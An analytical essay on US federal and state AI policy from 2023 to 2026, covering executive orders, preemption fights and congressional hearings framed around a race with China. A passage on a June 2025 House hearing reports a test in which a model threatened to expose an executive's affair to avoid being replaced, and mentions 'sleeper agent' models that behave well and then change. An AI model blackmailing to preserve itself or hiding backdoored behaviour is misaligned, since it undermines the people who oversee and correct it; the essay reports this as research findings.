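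The order also gave critics a chance to be heard. It told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies' spending and rules for the president, to write guidance for regulators and publish a draft for public comment "to help ensure public trust". Regulators then had to submit plans consistent with the guidance. The order imposed no new safety duties on companies, and there was no federal rule for frontier models for Trump to remove.

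Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), begins with AI's "promise and peril" and also appeals to patriotism. Biden credited "the creativity, diversity, and decency of our people" with America's success in past eras of rapid change, and wrote that the speed of AI's progress compelled the United States to lead. But he added that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and also meant pioneering safeguards for using the technology responsibly and promoting them abroad, even among competitors.

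The most important safety requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example made loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop them, a reason for reporting to the federal government.

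Until the department wrote a more precise definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

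A company had to tell the government what it was training or planned to train, how it protected the training process and finished model from theft, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until official testing guidance existed, it had to report any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events, and the model's ability to copy itself. The reporting duty did not let the government block or delay a release, so officials who learned about a danger would need some other power to act on it.

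The order covered much more than frontier models. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024), Harris and Jaikaran of the Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 specific actions assigned to over 50 federal bodies. Many concerned civil rights, workers, consumers or privacy. Someone could therefore dislike the order for its size or politics without opposing tests of models for biological risks.

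### The test of dominance

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed order 14179 three days later. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), as the new order is titled, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. The word "safe" appears in it only once, in the title of Biden's order.

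The most consequential part of the order is section 5, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. It required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the policy of dominance. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate", and grant every exemption the law allowed until they had done so.

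New presidents commonly review their predecessors' rules, but this instruction to officials also shifts the burden of proof, in the way Vance's supporters welcomed after his Paris speech a few weeks later. The words "may be" make it easy to put a measure on the list. The section doesn't require reviewers to consider how much harm the measure prevents, or whether a less burdensome one would prevent as much. An official who wanted to save a testing guideline could still argue that it served national security or human flourishing, since the order names both as purposes of dominance. But the official would have to make that argument even if reviewers hadn't shown that the guideline had slowed anyone down.

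### What the Action Plan cut and what it kept

On 23 July 2025 the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, which order 14179 had called for. At the launch, TIME reported, Trump said it would be American policy "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". Taken literally, that would rule out any safeguard that reduced the American lead at all. The plan itself is more moderate, though its introduction compares the contest with the Space Race and calls Biden's measures "dangerous actions", whereas the danger described in Biden's 2023 order was misused or uncontrolled AI.

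The plan's first recommendations are deregulatory. The White House proposed asking businesses and the public which federal regulations hindered AI, but not which ones protected people. OMB would work with agencies to repeal or revise rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Officials would also review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and settlements for any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Agencies would consider a state's AI laws when awarding funding, although the plan says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive".

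Those adverbs leave room to argue on the merits that a rule is necessary. But the plan gives no method for telling necessary rules from unnecessary ones, so the result would depend on who carried out the review. The plan is also not formally binding, as Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) note in a law firm's summary.

The news site Tech Policy Press described the plan as a deeper split from Biden's focus on AI safety, in an article by Lima-Strong (2025), *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*. Yet much of the later text concerns safety. The full version in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and policies, includes these recommendations:

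- **Interpretability and control.** The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would lead a programme to work out why models behave as they do, to control them and to make them harder to fool. The White House concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood".
- **Evaluation.** Agencies would get guidelines for testing the AI they use, with testbeds for trying it in realistic settings and meetings at least twice a year to share methods.
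- **Frontier risks.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would work with developers to test models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks.
- **Biosecurity.** Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. The plan asks for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".
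- **Incidents.** Agencies would prepare for failures of AI systems and share information about their vulnerabilities.

LawAI, a legal research institute, said it was "particularly excited" about the sections on frontier testing and interpretability. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, saw an emerging bipartisan consensus in many of the provisions. But it warned that withholding money from states with strict laws could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy.

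The administration still accepted some safety objections, including that models could help make weapons and that their designers could not fully explain them. The main change was who had to act. Biden had required developers to report, while the plan asks CAISI to test frontier models "in partnership with" developers, which depends on their cooperation. DNA screening is the exception, because laboratories would have to comply or lose federal money. That requirement applies to institutions that buy genetic material, not to companies that build AI models.

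### Whether the framing drove the change

Framing AI as a matter of American leadership does not by itself determine whether a government treats safety rules as barriers. Biden's order praised the national character and also imposed a reporting duty. Trump's 2019 order combined American leadership with public trust and safe deployment.

A defender of the framing explanation can answer that the language changed. Biden wrote about leading and said that leadership included safeguards, while Trump's 2025 texts are about dominance and a race. A country can lead by setting a good example, but it gets no credit in a race for pausing to check that it is safe to continue. On this view, the cause was a narrower idea of greatness, in which only finishing first counts. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits others, and the documents contain some evidence for those.

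The first piece of evidence is how Trump revoked Biden's AI order. According to the editorial notes that CustomsMobile reproduces, he did so in section 2(ggg) of order 14148, which is the fifty-ninth entry if the list runs through the alphabet in single, then double, then triple letters. Order 14148 repealed Biden's policies in bulk, on subjects from climate to immigration, so explaining why it included the AI order doesn't require a theory about China. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the AI order, which it said hindered innovation and promoted left-wing ideas.

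The Action Plan also reflects a general dislike of regulation. In it, the White House told OMB to review AI rules in line with Executive Order 14192, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", which covers the whole economy. An administration that was cutting rules for banks and power plants would probably have cut them for AI too.

The race is an even weaker explanation for the administration's campaign against what it saw as political bias. The plan recommends removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to AI risks. Developers could already ignore the guide, so editing it would not make them faster. The plan also says the government should buy large language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". That gives American companies a new standard they must prove they meet.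 If speed had been the overriding aim, the administration should have seen this requirement as a barrier too.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on building the data centres that American competitiveness in AI would need. Trump kept it for six months, then replaced it with his own order on speeding up permits for data centres. The replacement could be read as an attempt to erase Biden's record, but if that had been Trump's only aim, he would have dropped the order at once. Keeping it and later substituting a faster version is what someone trying to win a race might do.

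Official texts are weak evidence about motives, because they contain the reasons that officials were willing to publish. The two administrations also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of one phrase. Still, partisanship and deregulatory ideology explain the repeal of the 2023 order at least as well as the framing of AI as a race does. The framing is better at explaining which safety work survived. The plan justifies interpretability research by citing the military's need for predictable systems. It justifies testing American models partly on the grounds that they preview what adversaries will soon have. It gives much less attention to protecting the public from an American company's mistakes as a reason for safety work.

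### The ten-year moratorium

With no federal safety law for frontier models, the remaining pressure on developers came from the states. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, systems or automated decisions for ten years. It exempted some laws, including those that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like anything else. It set no federal safety standard to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

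The moratorium would have set a higher burden of proof for safety rules than the later Action Plan, whose review allowed rules to stand if they were shown to be worthwhile. Under the moratorium, a state's AI law would have been unenforceable until 2035 even if the state had overwhelming evidence that a model was dangerous.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to fit the rules for budget bills. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already opposed the House version, and seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about its effect on laws protecting children and the voices and likenesses of musicians. She and Cruz negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for such laws, but she then decided the exceptions were too weak and withdrew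 her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of preemption voted to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed. But objections clearly changed the decision. Senators offered amendments in response and then gave way, in the same summer that the White House was writing about a race for global dominance. The most influential objections concerned children, artists and the authority of the states, which Republican officials could raise without appearing to doubt that America should win. The vote does not show that the Senate accepted the case for regulating frontier models.

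Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new preemption language. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but could not get enough support.

### The order against state laws

Trump then acted alone. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The White House's web address for the order includes the words "eliminating state law obstruction", though these may be left over from a working title. In the order itself, Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", that companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win, and that "excessive State regulation thwarts this imperative".

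The order then gives three more specific reasons. Fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups. Some states, it claims, force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and it cites a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as an example. Some states also regulate conduct outside their borders, which the Constitution restricts. The order treats these problems as urgent because of the AI race with China, but courts and economists could examine each claim even if China had no AI industry.

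A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress has given it, can displace one. So Trump used indirect means, which CustomsMobile sets out in the order's full text:

1. Within 30 days the attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. Within 90 days the Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that made models alter truthful outputs or that forced developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
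3. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies would consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
4. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive conduct did the same.
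5. White House advisers would draft a law for Congress to pass.

Under the litigation provision, the federal government has to persuade a judge that a state law is unlawful, which is difficult. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The funding provision instead makes states choose between their law and the money, even if no court has ruled against the law.

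The order also assumed that a fragmented set of state AI laws threatens broadband projects, which officials would normally investigate first. It said the Commerce Department's notice "must also describe" this threat, but did not require anyone to find out whether it existed. The department's list of laws was similarly one-sided. The department had to identify burdensome laws and could add laws that promoted innovation, but the order did not ask for an estimate of the harm that any law prevented.

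The order accommodated some objections much more than others. It said the draft law should not override lawful state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or how state governments buy and use AI. These exceptions met one of the complaints that had helped defeat the moratorium. The order did not name rules against catastrophic risks from frontier models as an exception, though it left room for "other topics".

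In the resulting framework, published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection. It also advised against creating a new federal body to make AI rules. A law that followed these recommendations would remove most state rules on how developers test and secure frontier models, with no dedicated federal regulator to take over.

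The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. By the end of the year, neither the task force nor the threat to state funding had stopped the main state laws on frontier AI safety. Two of them became law after Trump signed the order.

### The state laws that advanced anyway

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the testing bill that Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump's order. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

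SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and manage serious risks, and to report safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York has already opened registration for the companies it covers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

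The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028.

These laws are closer to the reporting part of Biden's order than to SB 1047, because they mainly require developers to describe their precautions and disclose their failures. In that sense, Trump's repeal moved a disclosure duty from the federal government to the states. Some of the information now also goes to the public, whereas Biden's order sent it to the federal government.

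### The case for one national standard

The best argument for a single federal standard needs no appeal to China or national pride. A company trains a frontier model once and sells it in every state, so if California demands a change, Texans get the changed model too, although they had no vote on the California law. Federal agencies also have information that state officials usually lack, such as classified details about weapons, which helps them judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous. When something goes badly wrong, a company's engineers should be able to notify one office that has the power to act, without first working through several sets of forms and deadlines.

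Someone who wants strict rules can accept all of this. One well-staffed federal regulator might catch more than three small state offices would, and it would protect people in the 47 states without similar laws.

Parts of the argument are weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. Trump's order cites the burden on start-ups, but a company with $500 million in revenue can afford lawyers. The overlap between the laws also keeps the extra cost down. A developer that can report an incident to New York within 72 hours can send a version of the same report to California within 15 days, and it does not need a second safety programme. Congress can also learn from states that try different rules. If the Illinois audits turn out to be expensive and find nothing, Congress can take that into account when deciding whether to require them nationally.

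The content of the federal rule and its start date matter most. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a limit that they may not. The House moratorium would have blocked state rules without setting any federal ones. In the December order, Trump promised a national standard, but he decided that it must be "minimally burdensome" before anyone had assessed the risks it would address. The case for uniformity supports replacing state rules with a federal one, but not suspending them while Congress decides whether to write it.

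### Preemption in December 2026

A bipartisan draft from June 2026 came closer to such an exchange. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In return, the bill would write existing federal AI programmes into law, making it harder for a later president to cancel them (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

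The time limit helps answer the objection that preemption might leave nothing in place, because the states would regain their powers if Congress did not renew the ban. But three years is a long time in AI, and if the ban had started in January 2027 and covered the Illinois law, it would have suspended the audits before the first one took place. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

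Congress did not agree on this draft or any other before the midterm elections. Trump had issued an order on AI and cyber defence in June 2026, but in September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation and found no consensus among lawmakers. Later that month, News From The States, in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs.

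As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaced the states' frontier laws. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published in Lawfare, expect the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, but think it could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any such standard would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

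## Whose objections Congress hears, and on what terms

A federal safety standard would have to pass Congress, where witnesses usually raise safety objections at committee hearings. They submit written statements, read a short version aloud and answer questions. Members may use a hearing to investigate a problem or prepare a bill, or just to publicize a position they already hold.

The majority party runs each congressional committee. The committee's chair chooses a hearing's subject and title and most of its witnesses, though the minority can usually invite at least one. The chair speaks first and calls on members, who generally get five minutes each. An objection can therefore fail without anyone considering whether it is right, because the chair invited nobody who holds it or members spent their time on something else.

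*Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) shows how much a committee chair can decide before a hearing begins. The Senate Commerce Committee hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race", would examine how removing regulatory barriers "can accelerate innovation and secure U.S. dominance". The agenda did not include whether removing them would do so. Ted Cruz picked witnesses to represent the AI supply chain, which the notice divided into infrastructure, hardware and software, and all four ran technology companies. This was a sensible way to learn about chips and data centres, but it left out anyone who specialised in AI's risks.

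Time limits also affect what Congress hears. At a House hearing in June 2025, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken which norms an international agreement on AI must contain. Mahnken began by explaining how far off such an agreement was. Moulton, short of time, cut in and moved on, and later asked another witness to reply in writing. He plainly wanted an answer, but under the hearing's format he had only about a minute to get one.

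### Leach's study of six Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the closest study of what gets said at such hearings. It covers six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats had the majority. Topics included general rules for AI, journalism, election deepfakes and the accounts of industry insiders, and 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes and wrote memos on the shared ideas about AI that they expressed.

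She found three such ideas. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman told senators that OpenAI's systems might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal left out Altman's qualification, so an objection now has to outweigh a benefit that the chair treats as certain.

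The second idea is that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia said that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, used the same image. When Blumenthal considered a pause in AI development, he said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of that day's three witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for one. Blumenthal did not dispute the danger they described, but he set aside their remedy by predicting that it would not happen. He may well have been right, but a senator who makes that prediction also helps decide whether Congress acts.

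Leach calls the third idea AI nationalism, a term she borrows from Hogarth and widens to mean the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company Deep Media, contrasted China's state-driven regulation with Europe's rights-driven approach and America's market-driven one, and warned senators against copying China. Dally wanted senators to balance national security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Beijing was building the Communist Party's values into its AI, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy. In Leach's view, this way of talking "works to foreclose opportunities for critique".

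The quotations show that both witnesses and senators talked this way, but they are much weaker evidence that the talk closed off criticism. Gupta also said that "something needs to be done", and Dally treated the abuse of AI as a concern, even if he weighed it against the American lead. Leach did the coding alone, so no second reader checked her themes. She also gives examples instead of counts, so a reader cannot tell how common each idea was or how often somebody disputed it.

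Her witness figures are also inconsistent. She writes that 21 people testified, but later that industry representatives were "ten of sixteen participants". Her appendix lists all 21 and labels eight as tech industry only. To reach ten, she would have to add Bengio and the psychologist Gary Marcus, whom she classes as both academics and industry. Both are among the best-known advocates of regulating AI. Industry was the largest group, but her abstract overstates its presence by saying it "overwhelmingly" dominated the witness table.

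A bigger problem for Leach's argument is that the people she quotes went on to propose strict regulation. She writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI's development or limit the companies' power. But Altman asked the subcommittee for a licensing agency at its first hearing. In September 2023, less than two months after dismissing a pause, Blumenthal and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license advanced models. Talk of inevitability and American values ruled out a pause, but not strict regulation.

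### Three hearings compared

The first of Leach's hearings took place on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. Two hearings from 2025 are useful to compare because both had the race with China in their titles or official purpose, but much more was said about danger in one than in the other.

| Hearing | Witnesses | Safety matters raised | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) | The industry could do the world serious harm | Altman proposed licences and Marcus proposed safety reviews before release; Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology |
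| Senate Commerce Committee, 8 May 2025 | Altman, Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | Whether AI needs federal technical standards; effects on jobs and human relationships | On standards, three witnesses said yes; Altman said they were unnecessary but could help |
| House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 25 June 2025 | Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Jack Clark (Anthropic) | Loss of control; blackmail by a model in a test; hidden behaviour in models | Clark pointed to company research and federal testing; Beall wanted classified tests and narrow talks with China; Mahnken feared that too much caution would slow the country |

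The official framing of both 2025 hearings included the race, so the race cannot explain the difference between them. The witness lists explain more. Cruz invited four executives with products to sell. The House committee invited one executive, whose company campaigns on safety, and an advocate, Beall, who came to discuss superintelligence. The policies each chair wanted in response to the race also mattered. Cruz wanted fewer rules, while John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House committee, wanted tighter export controls, and testimony that AI is dangerous does not weaken the case for those.

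### Altman on licensing, 2023 to 2025

At the 2023 hearing, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He proposed a new federal agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He also asked that any new law leave room for "smaller companies, open source models" and researchers working at a smaller scale. Leach reads that request as an appeal to the American dream. It also fits the rest of Altman's proposal, which would have applied strict rules only to a few very capable systems and regulated everybody else lightly.

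*Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) described the lawmakers Altman faced two years later as "largely friendly and deferential". According to PBS News' *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*, Cruz opened by saying that the country had reached "a fork in the road", and that one path was its history of entrepreneurial freedom. He later asked Altman how much a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior government approval would harm America's chances of winning the race. Altman answered that it would be disastrous.

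The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because licensing a developer is different from approving every product, and an agency can do either well or badly. But both require a company to get the government's permission before proceeding, and Altman had volunteered that idea in 2023. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, called the session "a notable shift in posture" for some industry leaders, including Altman, and reported that all four witnesses urged a hands-off approach.

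The race narrative is one of several possible reasons for the change. By 2025, OpenAI had much more revenue to lose, the European Union had passed a law that American companies disliked, and the new administration had made its preferences clear. Altman may also have concluded that licensing was a bad idea. His testimony is not enough to determine which of these reasons explain the change.

The change in the senators' questions is easier to see. In 2023 they asked witnesses what rules Congress should write. In 2025 Cruz asked how badly a rule would hurt the country's chance of winning, which a witness can answer fully without mentioning anything the rule might prevent. His question brought the race argument's heavier burden of proof into a five-minute exchange.

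Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, also accepted the race. Her office's account, the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, quotes her wish to let the executives "do what they do best". But she used the race to argue for a modest safeguard. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records her asking each witness for a yes or no on whether the industry needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support the development of standards. After Su, Intrator and Smith said yes, she compared AI to electricity and presented standards as something the country would want if it wanted to move fast. Standards were well received in that room as an aid to speed, but the exchange doesn't show how the same witnesses would have received a standard that delayed a release.

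### Loss of control in a hearing about China

The House Select Committee on China titled its hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". In his advance notice, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), Moolenaar promised to examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes, and he opened the hearing by announcing a new Cold War. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a rogue army of machines, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

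Krishnamoorthi first linked this danger to Beijing, which he said was making an all-out push to dominate artificial general intelligence. But he then said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe".

That would put the burden of proof on developers. He said he was drafting an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He and Moolenaar introduced a different bill that day, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models.

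Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. The second was toward artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and he called this race "humanity against time". He favoured deregulation and faster deployment in the first race. For the second, he asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and to consider narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems looked imminent, provided each side could verify the other's actions. Separating the races let him argue for both American dominance and restraint in one five-minute statement.

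Clark (2025) argued in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that winning was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement", because the country also had to get safety right. He described a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a job at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, and that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour outside these extreme experiments.

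Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because AI companies do this research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with CAISI. Dunn then asked whether Chinese models could behave well for months and then change. Clark said that researchers had built such "sleeper agents", and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a model for them. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. He had a point, because publishing evidence that a model misbehaves does not stop it from doing so, and Clark had offered no rule that would.

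Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, put the conflict most directly. He said safety and speed seemed to him to be competing values, and asked how much getting safety right would reduce the chance of winning. Clark answered that airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars, and that he saw no trade-off so far. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, since American carmakers fought airbag rules for years. Mahnken said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down, and that he suspected nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about risks. China's rules for generative AI had by then been in force for almost two years, though they deal largely with political content. Johnson did not ask the witnesses for evidence.

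*Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, includes the verdict that this was "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Members of both parties took loss of control seriously, and nobody suggested that raising it was disloyal. The objection did well on the first test of legitimacy but less well on the second, because the discussion kept moving from American models to Chinese ones. Clark himself said of the blackmail result that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China", and a committee on China can act much more easily on the second half of that sentence.

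The third test is whether any of this could change a decision. The Senate was then considering a moratorium on state AI laws, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether it would help the country compete. Beall said that thousands of state bills would slow companies down but that the public wanted guardrails, so ideally he would combine federal rules with preemption. Clark wanted to keep the states' options open until a federal framework existed. Moulton hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes. The Senate removed the moratorium six days later, though mostly for other reasons.

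### The hearings of 2026

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, warned that China's new coal plants had left America on the verge of losing, Roll Call reported. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, described "an overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race" and attacked the administration for selling chips to China. Both took the race for granted and argued about how America should run it.

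Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, was less comfortable with the phrase. At a Ways and Means subcommittee hearing that month, he called it commonplace and worried that "we just keep saying it and what strategies do we have?" He was asking for a plan, not safeguards, but an official who has to produce a plan also has to state the drawbacks of a given rule, which everyone can avoid by repeating the slogan.

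By June some members were using competition with China as an argument for safeguards rather than against them. Lawmakers from both parties warned at a Senate hearing that America could lose its edge over China unless it strengthened safeguards around AI, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). "Safeguards" can mean testing a model for dangerous behaviour or keeping chips and trade secrets out of Chinese hands, but only testing answers a safety objection. The same week Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reported bipartisan support for keeping the American lead.

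The terms on which Congress heard objections in 2025 largely held. Objectors could get a hearing, and they did best when they presented a safeguard as a way to win. Then in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the resignation had startled some lawmakers into paying attention. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, and Solender (2026) called this a rare bipartisan moment in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

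### The safety bill that one senator stopped

On 29 September 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and amendments. A single senator's objection is enough to block such a request, and Cruz objected.

According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

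Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible" and that he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching the biggest initial public offerings in history would regulate themselves if doing so hurt their share price. Andy Kim of New Jersey cited the safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks.

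Cruz did not dismiss the danger. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. He gave several reasons for objecting:

- Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges".
- Federal standards for advanced AI also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws.
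- The United States was in an economic and ideological race with China.
- Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

The complaint about haste is strong. The bill did not yet have a number, and Warner was asking a hundred senators to create a regulator without amendment. Senators often make such requests knowing that someone will refuse, because the refusal puts an opponent on record. The point about judges also addresses the merits, since a board that can hold up a product needs some check on its power. But it concerns who should decide, not how likely the harm is.

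The reference to China is weaker, because Roll Call's account includes no estimate from Cruz of how much the bill would shorten the American lead. If every day of access delayed the release by a day, the bill's 45-day minimum would take up about half of a 93-day lead, a serious loss. But Trump's June 2026 order asked companies for up to 30 days, so the bill's minimum was only 15 days longer than a period the administration considered acceptable. The larger difference was that Warner's version was compulsory.

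Warner had tried to preempt the China argument two weeks earlier in a PBS News interview, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026). Like Cantwell, he accepted that the US was in a race and argued that his proposal was compatible with it.

Preemption may have mattered more to Cruz than patriotism. He had backed limits on state AI laws since 2025, and blocking a bill without them preserved his leverage to negotiate for them. If preemption was the main obstacle, he should accept a compulsory 45-day review in a bill that also displaces state laws. If he would still refuse, the AI race or a general dislike of regulation is the better explanation. Hawley, also a Republican, published an article on the day of the objection calling for mandatory testing of models before deployment on national security grounds, so party loyalty does not fully explain the objection.

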